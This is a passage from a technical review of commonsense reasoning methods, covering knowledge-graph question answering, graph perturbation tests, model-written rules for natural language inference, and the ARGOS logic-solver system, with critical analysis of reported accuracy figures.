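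The counter did best when it used only concepts named in the question or the option. Adding up to 256 intermediate concepts left accuracy the same or slightly lower. A missing premise such as "adults work in offices" would often involve an intermediate concept, as in the path from "adult" through "work" to "office".

The relation types may matter less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues, using a different language model and network, merged ConceptNet's 17 relation types into one, and accuracy did not fall. Their word-association graph, which has no labelled relations, gave results statistically indistinguishable from ConceptNet's.

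QA-GNN doesn't necessarily count links internally just because the counter matches its score. Its behaviour on the round brush example suggests that it does something more, since a pure count must give a question and its negation the same graph score if linking skips the word "not". But that extra ability helps so little on CommonsenseQA that the counter loses nothing without it.

Wang and colleagues' results also show how much chance inflates rescue rates on this test. Two training runs of the same counter each scored about 74.5%, but the questions that both runs got right made up only 69% of the test. The second run therefore appears to rescue about 21% of the first run's errors and to damage about 7% of its right answers. QA-GNN's minimum rescue rate of 15% is below that 21%, although its net gain held up across repeated runs.

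### Altering every fact

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, approached the question from the other side. They trained MHGRN and a simpler path-based network with the real ConceptNet, froze them, and then altered every triple in the graph before testing. If the networks reasoned from the facts as a person would, nonsense facts should have ruined their answers. The researchers altered the graph in five ways:

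- Relation swapping exchanges the relations of two randomly chosen triples.
- Relation replacement gives a triple the relation that a separate scoring model finds least plausible for its two concepts.
- Edge rewiring replaces the second concept with one that has no link to the first.
- Edge deletion removes triples until only ten remain in the whole graph.
- Learned replacement trains a program by trial and error to choose new relations that make the triples implausible while keeping the network's accuracy high.

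The table gives MHGRN's results with BERT-base, a smaller language model than RoBERTa-large. The last column is the scoring model's average estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a triple in the altered graph is to belong in ConceptNet.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Plausibility of triples (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.4% | 62.0% | – |
| Original | 57.2% | 68.0% | 0.94 |
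| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 67.3% | 0.83 |
| Relations replaced | 52.2% | 67.6% | 0.33 |
| Edges rewired | 52.2% | 67.0% | 0.51 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% | 0.93 |
| Learned replacement | 55.5% | 67.7% | 0.31 |

Raman and colleagues conclude that the graph can change extensively "with little to no effect on performance". That is fair for OpenBookQA but not for CommonsenseQA, where the four simple alterations eliminated the whole gain and three of them left MHGRN more than a point below BERT alone. The learned replacement preserved a little over half of the gain. The simple alterations show that a network trained on correct relations comes to depend on them, at least on questions that crowdworkers wrote from the same graph. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, whose network never came to depend on the relation labels because they removed them before training.

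The OpenBookQA column is more surprising. MHGRN kept 5.6 points of its 6-point gain with only ten triples left in the entire graph, so those points can't have come from facts it had at test time. It still scored 66.4% when the researchers replaced the graph's entire contribution with zeros. Most likely, training with the extra module changed how the rest of the system handled the text. The test has only 500 questions, so differences of a point or so between the altered graphs are not meaningful.

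The learned replacement supports a narrower conclusion than the other rows because the program searched for implausible triples that would leave the answers unchanged. It shows that some set of implausible triples can account for part of the score, but not that every such set would.

These systems also produce explanations by listing the paths that received the most weight. For each test, Raman and colleagues took 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and asked three people to rate the top path for each answer option from 0 to 1. For a question about a man who chose a more personal alternative to printed cards, the original graph gave "print, Antonym, handwritten", and the altered one gave "print, NotDesires, handwritten".

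| Graph | Readable (CommonsenseQA) | Relevant (CommonsenseQA) | Readable (OpenBookQA) | Relevant (OpenBookQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Learned replacement | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The raters agreed only slightly, so small differences in the table are not informative. The low relevance ratings are harder to dismiss. Even when the model used the original graph and answered correctly, raters seldom thought the path was related to the question.

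### Whether a fact served as a premise

In the example of Harry and *Walden*, the role of each supplied premise is easy to check. Deleting Person(Harry) changes Prover9's output from "True" back to "Uncertain". A fact serves as a premise when the answer depends on what the fact states. A rise in average accuracy does not show that dependence, because accuracy can also rise when well-connected options tend to be right, as with the counter, or when the extra module changes the training, as seems to have happened on OpenBookQA.

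In *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, Aglionby and Teufel (2022) ran a test similar to the deletion test on whole subgraphs. They shuffled the subgraphs between questions, so a question about glue sticks might come with facts about rivers, and retrained each system ten times. QA-GNN's average accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 70.3% to 69.7%, and MHGRN's from 69.7% to 69.1%. Neither change was statistically significant. On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN did slightly better with the wrong subgraphs.

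Their average for QA-GNN with the right subgraphs is also about three points below the score Yasunaga and colleagues published, so there was a smaller gain to lose. Their experiment doesn't rule out that a well-trained graph component helps, and the counter's 5.8-point gain over RoBERTa alone suggests that it can.

Aglionby and Teufel then made the system rely on its graph by freezing the language model, so that it could not learn the task, and removing the model's direct route to the final score. QA-GNN's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell to 30.5%, compared with 19.5% with shuffled subgraphs, which is chance level. The right subgraph therefore contains information about the answer, but when the language model can learn the task, it seems to make most of that information redundant. They conclude that developers should not treat the highlighted paths as the system's reasons, because much of the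 reasoning takes place in the language model and does not appear in those paths.

A system could still use a triple as a premise on some questions. To show this, researchers would need to remove or reverse the one triple a person would cite, and check whether the answer changes more often than when they remove an unrelated triple. Average scores with and without a graph can't establish whether a system does this.

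### Triples in prompts

Larger models had already overtaken this design by the time QA-GNN appeared. On the official CommonsenseQA leaderboard, UnifiedQA, a language model with 11 billion parameters and no graph, scored 79.1%, against 76.1% for QA-GNN with about 360 million. Current models are far more capable than either, so the scores in this section don't show how well today's systems do. Added facts also can't settle every question on this test, because some of its answers are matters of taste. Lin and colleagues cite a question about what constant travel to new places is likely to be. The official answer is "exhilarating", and "exhausting" counts as wrong.

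With large language models, researchers no longer need a graph network because they can turn a triple into a sentence and put it in the prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using Llama 2-Chat, an open model from 2023, on 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions. Without training on the test or added facts, the model scored 56.8%.

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy |
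|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.8% |
| The most similar ConceptNet triple | 58.6% |
| That triple plus a two-triple chain around the question's main concept | 59.8% |
| One to three unrelated triples, not connected to each other | 53.2–54.0% |
| A chain of two unrelated triples | 55.6–57.2% |
| A chain of three unrelated triples | 56.7–57.6% |
| One to three Wikipedia passages | 54.6–55.0% |

The ranges cover different numbers of triples or different ways of choosing the chain. The result that drew attention is in the sixth row, where three connected triples unrelated to the question raised accuracy by up to 0.7 points. Kim and colleagues attribute this gain to the reasoning structure in the chain, but the figures are too weak to support that. A gain of 0.7 points is nine questions, which chance alone could easily produce, and the other version of the three-triple chain scored just below the baseline.

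Two nearly identical conditions in the experiment provide an unintended measure of its noise. Each adds a single unrelated triple, drawn on its own in one condition and taken as the first link of a chain in the other. One scored 53.6% and the other 56.0%, a gap more than three times the gain attributed to the chain.

The other rows are more credible. Unconnected, unrelated triples lowered accuracy by about three points in all three versions. Relevant triples helped a little. The best combination added 3 points, or 36 questions, but it was the best of many combinations tried on the same questions. Position mattered as much as content. The most similar triple raised accuracy by 1.8 points when it came before the question and lowered it by 2.3 when it came after. If the model were using the triple as a premise, the triple's position should not matter that much.

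More recent systems put more effort into choosing the facts. Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs*, describes KnowGPT, a system that learns by trial and error which part of a graph to extract for a question and which of several formats to write it in. The thesis also devotes two chapters to finding wrong triples in graphs before a model uses them.

The older design of linking, extracting and scoring is still used for questions about specific facts. In *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026) have a language model produce a pool of candidate answers, because the right one is often among the first 10 to 40 even when it isn't first. They connect each candidate to the question through the shortest paths in Wikidata, a public graph of facts about people, places and works, and train a program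 to rank the candidates using the resulting subgraphs. This method suits a question about someone's grandmother better than one about glue sticks, because a path of two parent links can lead directly to the answer. The program's inputs include path length and subgraph density, which are measures of connection, like the counter's. A better ranking would therefore not by itself show that the program used the content of the facts.

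## Model-written commonsense rules in textual inference

A language model can also write the missing fact. This avoids two weaknesses of ConceptNet, the crude matching of words to concepts and the gaps in what people recorded. But a model given the question can write a premise that suits a particular answer, as DeepSeek did when Feng and Hunter gave it the conclusion.

### Generated knowledge prompting

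Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, split the work between two models.

1. GPT-3 reads five examples, each pairing a question with a statement that helps to answer it without giving the answer away. For the number of wings on a penguin, the statement is that birds have two wings and a penguin is a kind of bird.
2. GPT-3 then writes up to 20 statements for a new question.
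3. A second model, T5, answers the question once unaided and once with each statement in its input. Each time it gives every option a probability.
4. The system returns the option that reached the highest probability in any of these runs.

On QASC, an eight-option test of school science, this raised T5's accuracy from 44.9% to 55.0%. For example, when asked what sponges mainly eat, T5 first chose "cartilage". When given the statement that sponges eat bacteria and other tiny organisms, it chose "krill and plankton".

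Two experts then examined statements that had changed an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, without knowing which change each had caused. Of the statements that had corrected an answer, they rated 93% as helpful. Of those that had made an answer wrong, they rated 39% as harmful and 21% as helpful, so a statement that looks useful to a person can still lead a model to a wrong answer.

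Every QASC question has a correct option, and a good statement links the question to it. In natural language inference, the correct answer is often that no link exists.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how two sentences relate. The first is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The standard dataset, SNLI, comes from Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and asked for three new captions. The instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" to illustrate the three labels:

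- **Entailment:** the hypothesis is definitely true, as in "There are animals outdoors."
- **Neutral:** the hypothesis might be true, as in "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- **Contradiction:** the hypothesis is definitely false, as in "The pets are sitting on a couch."

These labels are looser than a solver's True, Unknown and False, because the instructions told workers to use the caption and what they knew about the world. *Filling the Gap* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025), also known as *Commonsense on Demand*, gives an SNLI pair that depends on such knowledge. The premise describes a woman with a green headscarf, a blue shirt and a very big grin, and the hypothesis is that the woman has been shot. The hypothesis contradicts the premise given the missing rule that people who have been shot typically show injury or distress, not a big grin.

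A solver would not reach this label, because a woman shot years ago can grin today. The label depends on both sentences describing the same moment, and the rule is only typically true, like the default that birds fly.

Whether a premise is missing depends partly on what the annotators were told. The raters for *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, a 2026 study of how language models handle corrupted data, judged each pair from the premise alone and could flag a pair as unusable if it needed outside knowledge. Under those instructions, a system that supplied a rule would violate the terms of the task.

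Neutral is also the label people agree on least. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement of 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, where 1 is perfect.

SNLI's captions are short and simple. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built a harder test, *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), using longer passages from Wikipedia and, later, from news, fiction and other sources. They gave each writer a passage and a label, and asked for a hypothesis that a strong model of the time would get wrong. Other people checked that the label was right. The researchers repeated this over three rounds, each against a stronger model.

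### A rule for every pair

Jayaweera and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs from each dataset, with roughly a third under each label. They tested two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both are well behind today's best models, so the changes in their scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

The model first read both sentences and wrote one commonsense rule connecting them. Then, with no memory of that step, the same model read the pair and the rule and chose a label. For the baseline, the model chose a label without a rule and then explained its choice in a sentence. The researchers ran everything five times and averaged the results.

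The table gives the results on SNLI. The last column is calculated from the other two and the number of pairs under each label.

| Model | Rules | All pairs | Neutral pairs | Entailment and contradiction pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Without | 69.5% | 57.1% | about 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | With | 65.9% | 31.5% | about 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Without | 76.8% | 95.8% | about 67% |
| gpt-oss-120b | With | 79.2% | 73.9% | about 82% |

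The rules helped both models on pairs that have a relation and hurt both on neutral pairs, which have none. The damage rate on neutral pairs was at least 45% for Llama and at least 23% for gpt-oss-120b. The rescue rate on the other pairs was at least 30% for Llama and at least 44% for gpt-oss-120b. The overall scores changed by only a few points because these effects nearly cancelled out.

On these figures, rules improve Llama's accuracy only if fewer than about 22% of the pairs are neutral, and gpt-oss-120b's only if fewer than about 40% are. A third of SNLI's pairs are neutral because its designers asked for equal numbers of each label. A system that compares one claim with many documents would probably process a far higher share of unrelated pairs, and rules written this way would then lower the accuracy of both models.

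The picture on ANLI is similar, though the overall changes are even smaller.

| Model | Rules | All pairs | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Without | 63.3% | 73.3% | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | With | 63.8% | 85.4% | 65.8% | 36.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Without | 68.6% | 65.8% | 63.9% | 76.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | With | 66.8% | 80.2% | 76.0% | 43.0% |

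Jayaweera and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards "neutral" when they lack context, and that rules correct this. That fits gpt-oss-120b, which without rules labelled nearly every neutral SNLI pair correctly but missed a third of the others. It fits Llama less well, because Llama missed 43% of the neutral SNLI pairs without rules. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found a similar weakness in mathematical text, where Llama-3 labelled only 48% of neutral pairs correctly and called 35% of them contradictions. Rules move such a model further from "neutral", which is the wrong direction.

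### How much of the change comes from the rules

The prompt with the rule also included one worked example, while the baseline prompt had none and described the labels differently. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small open models on three inference datasets and found that, for most of the models, the label of a single example significantly affected accuracy. Examples labelled "entailment" worked best. A control in which each pair came with a rule written for a different pair would separate the effect of the rule from that of the other prompt changes, much as shuffled subgraphs did for QA-GNN.

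Llama's baseline accuracy on ANLI is unstable across two versions of Jayaweera and colleagues' paper. Its scores with rules are nearly the same in both. Without rules, it scores 38.3% on neutral pairs and 76.1% on contradictions in one version, and 51.4% and 63.3% in the other. In the version with the lower neutral score, rules did not reduce Llama's neutral accuracy on ANLI, but the other three combinations of model and dataset lost 21 to 26 points on neutral pairs. The overall loss on neutral pairs is therefore well supported, but its size for any one model is not.

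Jayaweera and colleagues passed only the finished rule to a fresh session, so their design may also understate what a model gains by working out a rule for itself. *Not the Example, but the Process* (2026) studied models that invent practice problems before answering a question, and found that the improvement came from inventing the problems in the same prompt rather than from the finished problems.

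Models trained on SNLI score much higher than either of these prompted models, at around 90% to 95% according to *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025). Part of the difference is that training teaches a model where SNLI's annotators drew the line between "might be" and "definitely", but it also teaches the annotators' habits. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, cite an earlier finding that a simple classifier can reach 67% on SNLI without seeing the premise, which is close to Llama's 69.5%.

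Adding commonsense facts may do little to improve a trained model's accuracy. Boufouss and colleagues turned each premise and hypothesis into triples, added facts from ConceptNet such as (girl, IsA, child), and trained a small language model on the triples alone. It scored 89.2% on SNLI with the ConceptNet facts and 89.5% without them. They did not repeat the comparison on ANLI, where the hypotheses share fewer words with the premises and a fact linking the two should matter more.

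### Links where there should be none

The instruction for writing rules explains much of the loss on neutral pairs. The model is told to write the knowledge "necessary to understand the relationship" between the two sentences, and this wording assumes they are related. The model still has to write something for a neutral pair, and a sentence that mentions the subject of both the premise and hypothesis easily reads as a reason to connect them.

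In one SNLI pair, a woman stands behind a girl and helps her with an experiment. The hypothesis is that a mother is helping her child complete the experiment. Without a rule, the model labeled the pair "neutral", with the explanation that nothing in the text confirms that they are mother and child. With the rule that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, it labeled the pair "entailment".

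The rule "every mother helps her child" is true, but the model used it backwards, inferring that a woman is a girl's mother because she helps her. By the same reasoning, a teacher who helps a girl would be her mother. A solver could not make this mistake, because the rule and "this woman helps this girl" do not together entail that the woman is the girl's mother. Checking whether the rule is true would not have caught the mistake.

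One remedy is to record which way a link runs. In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) sort ConceptNet's relations into two groups before putting them in the prompt. The first group contains steps compatible with entailment, which lead to a synonym or a more general concept, such as from "man" to "person". The second contains steps that are not compatible with it, which lead to a narrower concept, such as from "person" to "man", or a contrasting one, such as from "dog" to "cat". The step from "woman" to "mother" would fall in the second group. The paper reports gains of more than 10% for some models, mainly on pairs without an entailment. Those pairs can include contradictions as well as neutral pairs, so the gain alone doesn't show that the method prevents the loss on neutral pairs.

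In most of the cases Jayaweera and colleagues describe where a rule corrected the model, the model had first answered "neutral" because it read the text too literally. In one, a person rests above a metro entrance, and the hypothesis is that someone is standing near a metro station. Without the rule, the model answered "neutral" because the person is above the entrance, not near it. The rule stated that anyone resting above or beside a metro entrance is probably close to a station. This is hardly more than "if the premise, then the hypothesis", and a rule of that form can support any hypothesis. It is harmless here because it is true, but the model could just as easily have written one for the woman and the girl.

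An ANLI example shows that a rescue can rest on bad reasoning. The passage concerns Maurice Généreux, a Toronto doctor convicted in 1998 of prescribing drugs that two patients used to kill themselves in 1996. He was the first doctor in North America convicted of assisting a suicide, and Jack Kevorkian was convicted in 1999. The hypothesis is that Kevorkian's actions influenced Généreux. The model wrote the rule that nobody can be influenced by actions that happen after their own, and answered "contradiction", the dataset's label. But 1999 is the year of Kevorkian's conviction, and he may have acted early enough to influence Généreux.

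But Kevorkian was convicted in 1999, and his first assisted suicide took place in 1990, so he could well have influenced Généreux. The unaided model had answered "neutral" because the passage gives only the order of the convictions. That is the better answer, but the dataset's label marks it wrong, so the rule is credited with correcting an error.

A commonsense rule can also lead a model to override what a text states. A passage on obtaining a birth certificate in Connecticut lists a parent, guardian, grandparents or spouse as immediate family, and the hypothesis is that immediate family includes siblings. Without a rule, the model correctly answered "contradiction". After writing a rule that siblings usually count as immediate family, though particular policies may exclude them, it changed its answer to "neutral". The rule is accurate about families in general, but the passage's list, which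 omits siblings, settles the question for birth certificates in Connecticut.

### Selection with the answer in view

If rules help some pairs and hurt others, a system should use them only where they help. Jayaweera and colleagues tested this approach by having a third model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate each rule's helpfulness from 1 to 10. If the rating reached a threshold, the system used the answer given with the rule. Otherwise, it used the answer given without one. They used 500 pairs to choose a threshold of 8 or 9, depending on the model and dataset, and then applied it to the other 1,500.

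The selective version had the highest overall accuracy in every case, at 73.4% for Llama and 85.3% for gpt-oss-120b on SNLI. However, the prompt for Claude included the correct label and an instruction to keep it in mind while rating. A judge who knows that the correct label is "neutral" has good reason to give the rule about mothers a low rating, whereas the same rule would deserve a high rating if the label were "entailment". The rating therefore carries information about the correct answer, and the system uses it to choose between two answers.

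A judge could ignore the rule and look only at the correct label, discarding the rule if the label is "neutral" and keeping it otherwise. The last column of the table gives the accuracy this judge would produce, calculated from the scores above.

| Dataset and model | No rules | Rules for all pairs | Rules chosen by Claude | Rules chosen from the label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Llama-3.1-70B | 69.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% | about 74% |
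| SNLI, gpt-oss-120b | 76.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% | about 86% |
| ANLI, Llama-3.1-70B | 63.3% | 63.8% | 67.1% | about 69% |
| ANLI, gpt-oss-120b | 68.6% | 66.8% | 73.5% | about 77% |

The imaginary judge beats Claude in all four rows. The gains are therefore no evidence that anyone can pick out good rules by reading them, though this doesn't prove that Claude ignored the rules. Jayaweera and colleagues describe the judge as a stand-in for an oracle and acknowledge that such ratings usually aren't available in real use. A judge without the label is unlikely to do better than one with it, so the selective scores are best treated as an upper limit.

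The same problem affects the paper's claims about whether the rules are true. The researchers describe the selected rules as "highly factual", but the system selected them by their helpfulness rating, which can be high for a false rule that points to the correct label and low for a true rule that points elsewhere. They also conclude that most of gpt-oss-120b's rules were accurate and that Llama wrote more incorrect rules than correct ones. These conclusions also rest on helpfulness ratings, so they partly reflect how often each model's rules pointed to the correct label.

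Generated knowledge prompting chooses among statements without using the correct answer, by taking the one that makes the model most confident. This method would probably worsen the loss on neutral examples, because a rule that falsely links the premise to the hypothesis tends to make the model confidently predict "entailment".

Another option is to keep only statements closely related to the question. *When More Is Less* (2026) did this for questions about where objects are in a picture. Accuracy was highest when the filter kept only the most similar commonsense statements, and at some looser settings accuracy was lower than with no statements. ARGOS, which adds rules to a solver, also scores relevance without seeing the answer. But relevance alone would not have excluded the rule about mothers, which bears closely on both sentences. To reject it, a judge would have to notice that the rule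 and the premise together still don't support the hypothesis, which is the inference problem the rule was meant to help with.

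## ARGOS: adding missing rules to a logic solver

The language model inferred that a woman who helps a girl must be her mother. A logic solver would not have, because it draws only conclusions that follow from the rules it is given. Cotnareanu and colleagues built ARGOS to use this strictness. A language model writes the missing rules, and a solver draws the conclusions where it can. ARGOS extends earlier systems in which the model mainly translated problems into logic.

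### Systems that only translate

*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides a reasoning problem into parsing the text into formal statements, planning the steps that lead to an answer, and carrying out those steps. In this system, usually written SAT-LM, the language model only parses, and a solver called Z3 plans and carries out the steps. For example, the model might write x + y = 3 and x − y = 1 and set x − 2 as the value to find. Z3 finds that x is 2 and y is 1 and returns 0, so the model doesn't have to work out which equation to rearrange first.

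This helps on CLUTRR, a test that gives a short story about a family and asks how two members are related. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 named the right relation 40.8% of the time when it reasoned in words and 68.3% of the time when Z3 did the reasoning. Z3 detects when formulas contradict each other or when more than one answer fits them. SAT-LM gave no answer to 24% of the CLUTRR problems, either for one of these reasons or because a formula was invalid. Of the answers it gave, 89.9% were right.

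*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) adds a repair step. If the solver can't run the formulas, the model receives the error message and tries again. On FOLIO, an expert-written test that Olausson and colleagues also used, the share of GPT-4's translations that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%. The accuracy of those that ran did not improve (80.4% before, 79.9% after), because error messages only identify syntax errors. If a premise is missing but the formulas are grammatical, the solver returns "unknown" without an error message, and the system accepts that as the answer.

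The model sometimes fills a gap by accident while translating. Ye and colleagues show it recognising that red is a primary colour, a fact that a board-game puzzle left out but one of its rules required. This is not dependable, though, because GPT-4 failed to write down that *Walden* is a book even though that fact was in the text.

Cotnareanu and colleagues tested SAT-LM on a version of FOLIO that annotators had reworded to remove linking facts. It scored 43% on true/false questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. On CLUTRR it scored 50%, after they withheld the list of family rules that most solver-based systems are given. The comparison is slightly unfair to SAT-LM because they fixed the formulas in advance, so the language model could not add a missing fact while translating. That is probably why SAT-LM's score was identical with all three language models they tried.

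### One round of ARGOS

ARGOS works on statements that are simply true or false, such as Reads(Harry, Walden). A rule about everyone becomes one rule for each person or thing in the problem. A literal is one of these statements or its negation. The backbone is the set of literals that the premises already entail:

backbone(P) = all literals L such that P entails L

For a set of premises P and a question Q, each round goes as follows.

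1. The solver tests whether P, together with any rules added so far, entails Q or not-Q. If it entails either, ARGOS returns that answer.
2. Otherwise, the solver supplies the backbone.
3. The language model reads the premises and the added rules and answers "true" or "false" five times. If agreement passes a threshold, ARGOS returns the majority answer. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 each round.
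4. A program picks one or two literals from the backbone, starting with those that share a person or thing with the most other literals.
5. The model completes a rule that has those literals as its conditions.
6. The model scores the rule for common sense and for relevance. Both scores must exceed 0.3.
7. ARGOS adds the first rule that passes and starts the next round. If no rule passes, it returns the majority answer from step 3.

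ARGOS takes each new rule's condition from the backbone so that the rule's conclusion can join the backbone at once. In Harry's problem, the backbone initially contains only Reads(Harry, Walden). The model might complete "Reads(Harry, Walden) implies ..." with Person(Harry), and in the next round with Book(Walden). After the second round, the solver can prove that Harry gains knowledge. A rule with the condition "Harry is a student" would add nothing until the backbone contained that fact.

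The ranking in step 4 is a guess about what the problem concerns. If a text gives six facts about John and one about Jane, the question is more likely to be about John. But neither the ranking nor the relevance check uses the question itself. The model scores a new rule's relevance to the premises and earlier rules, so a rule can fit the text and still have no bearing on the answer.

The scores come from the model's probabilities for its next word. If *y* and *n* are the raw values that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No", then:

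relevance score = e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*)

For common sense, the prompt asks whether the rule seems contradictory, and the score is the probability of "No". On CLUTRR, it asks whether the rule seems true, and the score is the probability of "Yes". Many rules that are not contradictory are still not common sense. For example, Cotnareanu and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which "Rina drinks coffee and Mary loves Sam" produces "Rina is productive". The threshold of 0.3 is also low, since it admits a rule to which the model assigns a 69% probability of being contradictory.

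In a review of 50 rules that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had proposed on FOLIO, the relevance decisions were right 91% of the time, but the common-sense decisions only 76%. The common-sense check, which is meant to keep out false premises, wrongly accepted or rejected about one rule in four.

The score for the vote in step 3 is the summed confidence of the answers that agree with the majority, divided by five. The paper gives a maximum of 25 written-out answers per problem, on the grounds that the threshold reaches 0.5 after five rounds and any majority must then pass it. That would be true if the vote ignored confidence, but three matching answers out of five, each at 80% confidence, score only 0.48. Some CLUTRR problems took eight to ten rounds, which means 40 or more answers. The average was 18.4, slightly below the 20 that the rival self-consistency method used.

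### The arctic fox

The paper's worked example comes from a children's reading worksheet. The passage explains that some animals change colour and that the arctic fox is brown in summer and white in winter. The statement to judge is that the fox's coat turns white in winter "because white absorbs the sun and is warmer". The solver cannot settle it, because the passage doesn't mention what white does to sunlight. In a hypothetical run, ARGOS adds three rules, one per round:

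1. If the fox turns white in winter, it reflects the sun. This is true enough, since white surfaces reflect most of the light that reaches them.
2. If the fox reflects the sun, it does not absorb the sun. Read strictly, this is false. Nearly everything reflects some light and absorbs the rest, and a red apple does both. It is acceptable only if "reflects" means "reflects most of" and "absorbs" means "absorbs much of".
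3. If the fox does not absorb the sun and turns white in winter, then white does not absorb the sun. This is a bad inference. A white fox asleep in its den absorbs no sun either, and nothing follows about the colour white.

The solver then has "white does not absorb the sun", which contradicts part of the statement, so ARGOS answers "false". The answer is right and that literal is roughly true, but the rule that produced it is not sound. The rule involves the fox because of the requirement to start from the backbone. ARGOS also permits rules with no condition, so the model could have supplied the literal directly, and a reader could have checked it easily.

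The translation also leaves out "because". The formula for the statement consists of separate claims about white, the coat and the fox. If the worksheet had said that the coat turns white because white *reflects* the sun, the solver could have accepted the statement using similar rules, even though the usual explanation is camouflage.

The example also doesn't quite match the prompts in the paper's appendix. For every test except CLUTRR, the prompt asks the model to fill the blank with a "known predicate" and lists the predicates that already occur in the problem. "Reflects" does not occur in the fox problem. The model may ignore the list, but the instruction biases the search towards terms already in the text, and the missing fact may need a new one.

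### Why the answer should not depend on the rules chosen

Two runs of ARGOS can add different rules to the same problem. If one run could prove Q and the other not-Q, the answer would depend on which run we happened to use. Cotnareanu and colleagues argue that this cannot happen as long as all of common sense, which they treat as one set C, is consistent with the premises P. Suppose the two runs add C₁ and C₂, both drawn from C.

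1. P and C₁ together entail Q.
2. P and C₂ together entail not-Q.
3. Adding premises never removes a conclusion in classical logic, so P, C₁ and C₂ together entail both Q and not-Q, which is a contradiction.
4. C contains C₁ and C₂, so P and C together are contradictory as well.

This contradicts the assumption, so the two runs cannot disagree. The proof needs all the facts to be consistent together, not just each set to be consistent with the premises. For example, "Quakers are pacifists" and "Republicans are not pacifists" are each consistent with Richard Nixon being both a Quaker and a Republican, but the first implies that he was a pacifist and the second that he was not. Reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs of this kind.

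The proof also does not guarantee that the answer is true. If a set of beliefs is consistent but false, ARGOS would return the same wrong answer every time.

Some test problems violate the assumption. In one, the premises state that Fido is either a Bengal tiger or a cat, that all tigers are cats, and that no cat is a dog. Fido is a typical dog's name, and Llama 3 8B, prompted without any context, outputs that Fido is a dog. The common-sense check presents each rule without the premises, so it can't catch the conflict. Adding "Fido is a dog" makes the problem contradictory, and a contradiction entails every answer. In another problem, Detroit City is a horse, although the name suggests a city.

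A solver can easily test whether a new rule contradicts the premises by checking whether the rule and premises can all be true together. The published ARGOS procedure does not include this test.

### Results on FOLIO, CLUTRR and QUAIL

The tests used three open models, Mistral 7B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, because ARGOS requires raw probabilities, which are unavailable for most commercial models. The self-consistency baseline adds no rules and takes the majority answer from 20 attempts. QUAIL is a reading-comprehension test drawn largely from web pages, and many of its questions are vague because the rest of the page is missing.

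| Test | Model | SAT-LM | Self-consistency | ARGOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, reworded | Mistral 7B | 43% | 66% | 70% |
| FOLIO, reworded | Llama 3 8B | 43% | 71% | 81% |
| FOLIO, reworded | Llama 3 70B | 43% | 77% | 80% |
| CLUTRR | Mistral 7B | 50% | 59% | 78% |
| CLUTRR | Llama 3 8B | 50% | 69% | 76% |
| CLUTRR | Llama 3 70B | 50% | 69% | 78% |
| QUAIL | Mistral 7B | 53% | 70% | 82% |
| QUAIL | Llama 3 8B | 53% | 68% | 82% |
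| QUAIL | Llama 3 70B | 53% | 75% | 80% |

On three easier tests, where self-consistency already scored between 81% and 99%, ARGOS stayed within about four points of it.

The CLUTRR gains are the most reliable because that test had 1,000 problems. The reworded FOLIO had only 108, so the gain was about 11 questions with Llama 3 8B and about three with Llama 3 70B. With so few questions, each FOLIO score is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the three-question gain could easily be luck. The paper gives intervals of only about one point either side of each FOLIO score, so those intervals must measure something narrower.

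ARGOS's gain on QUAIL shrinks when the test includes problems that were badly translated into logic. Claude Opus 4 translated the QUAIL text, and Cotnareanu and colleagues discarded the problems whose translation failed. When they kept those problems, ARGOS with Llama 3 8B fell from 82% to 73%. On FOLIO it lost only about two points. A deployed system would have to answer the badly translated questions too, so 73% is the more realistic figure.

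Cotnareanu and colleagues ran ARGOS again for their later paper on probabilistic common sense. With the same model, it scored 78% on FOLIO and 73% on QUAIL, the same scores the first paper reports when failed translations are kept. Self-consistency scored 71% and 70%. By these figures, the added rules raise accuracy by seven points on FOLIO and three on QUAIL. The QUAIL gain is about a fifth of the one in the table.

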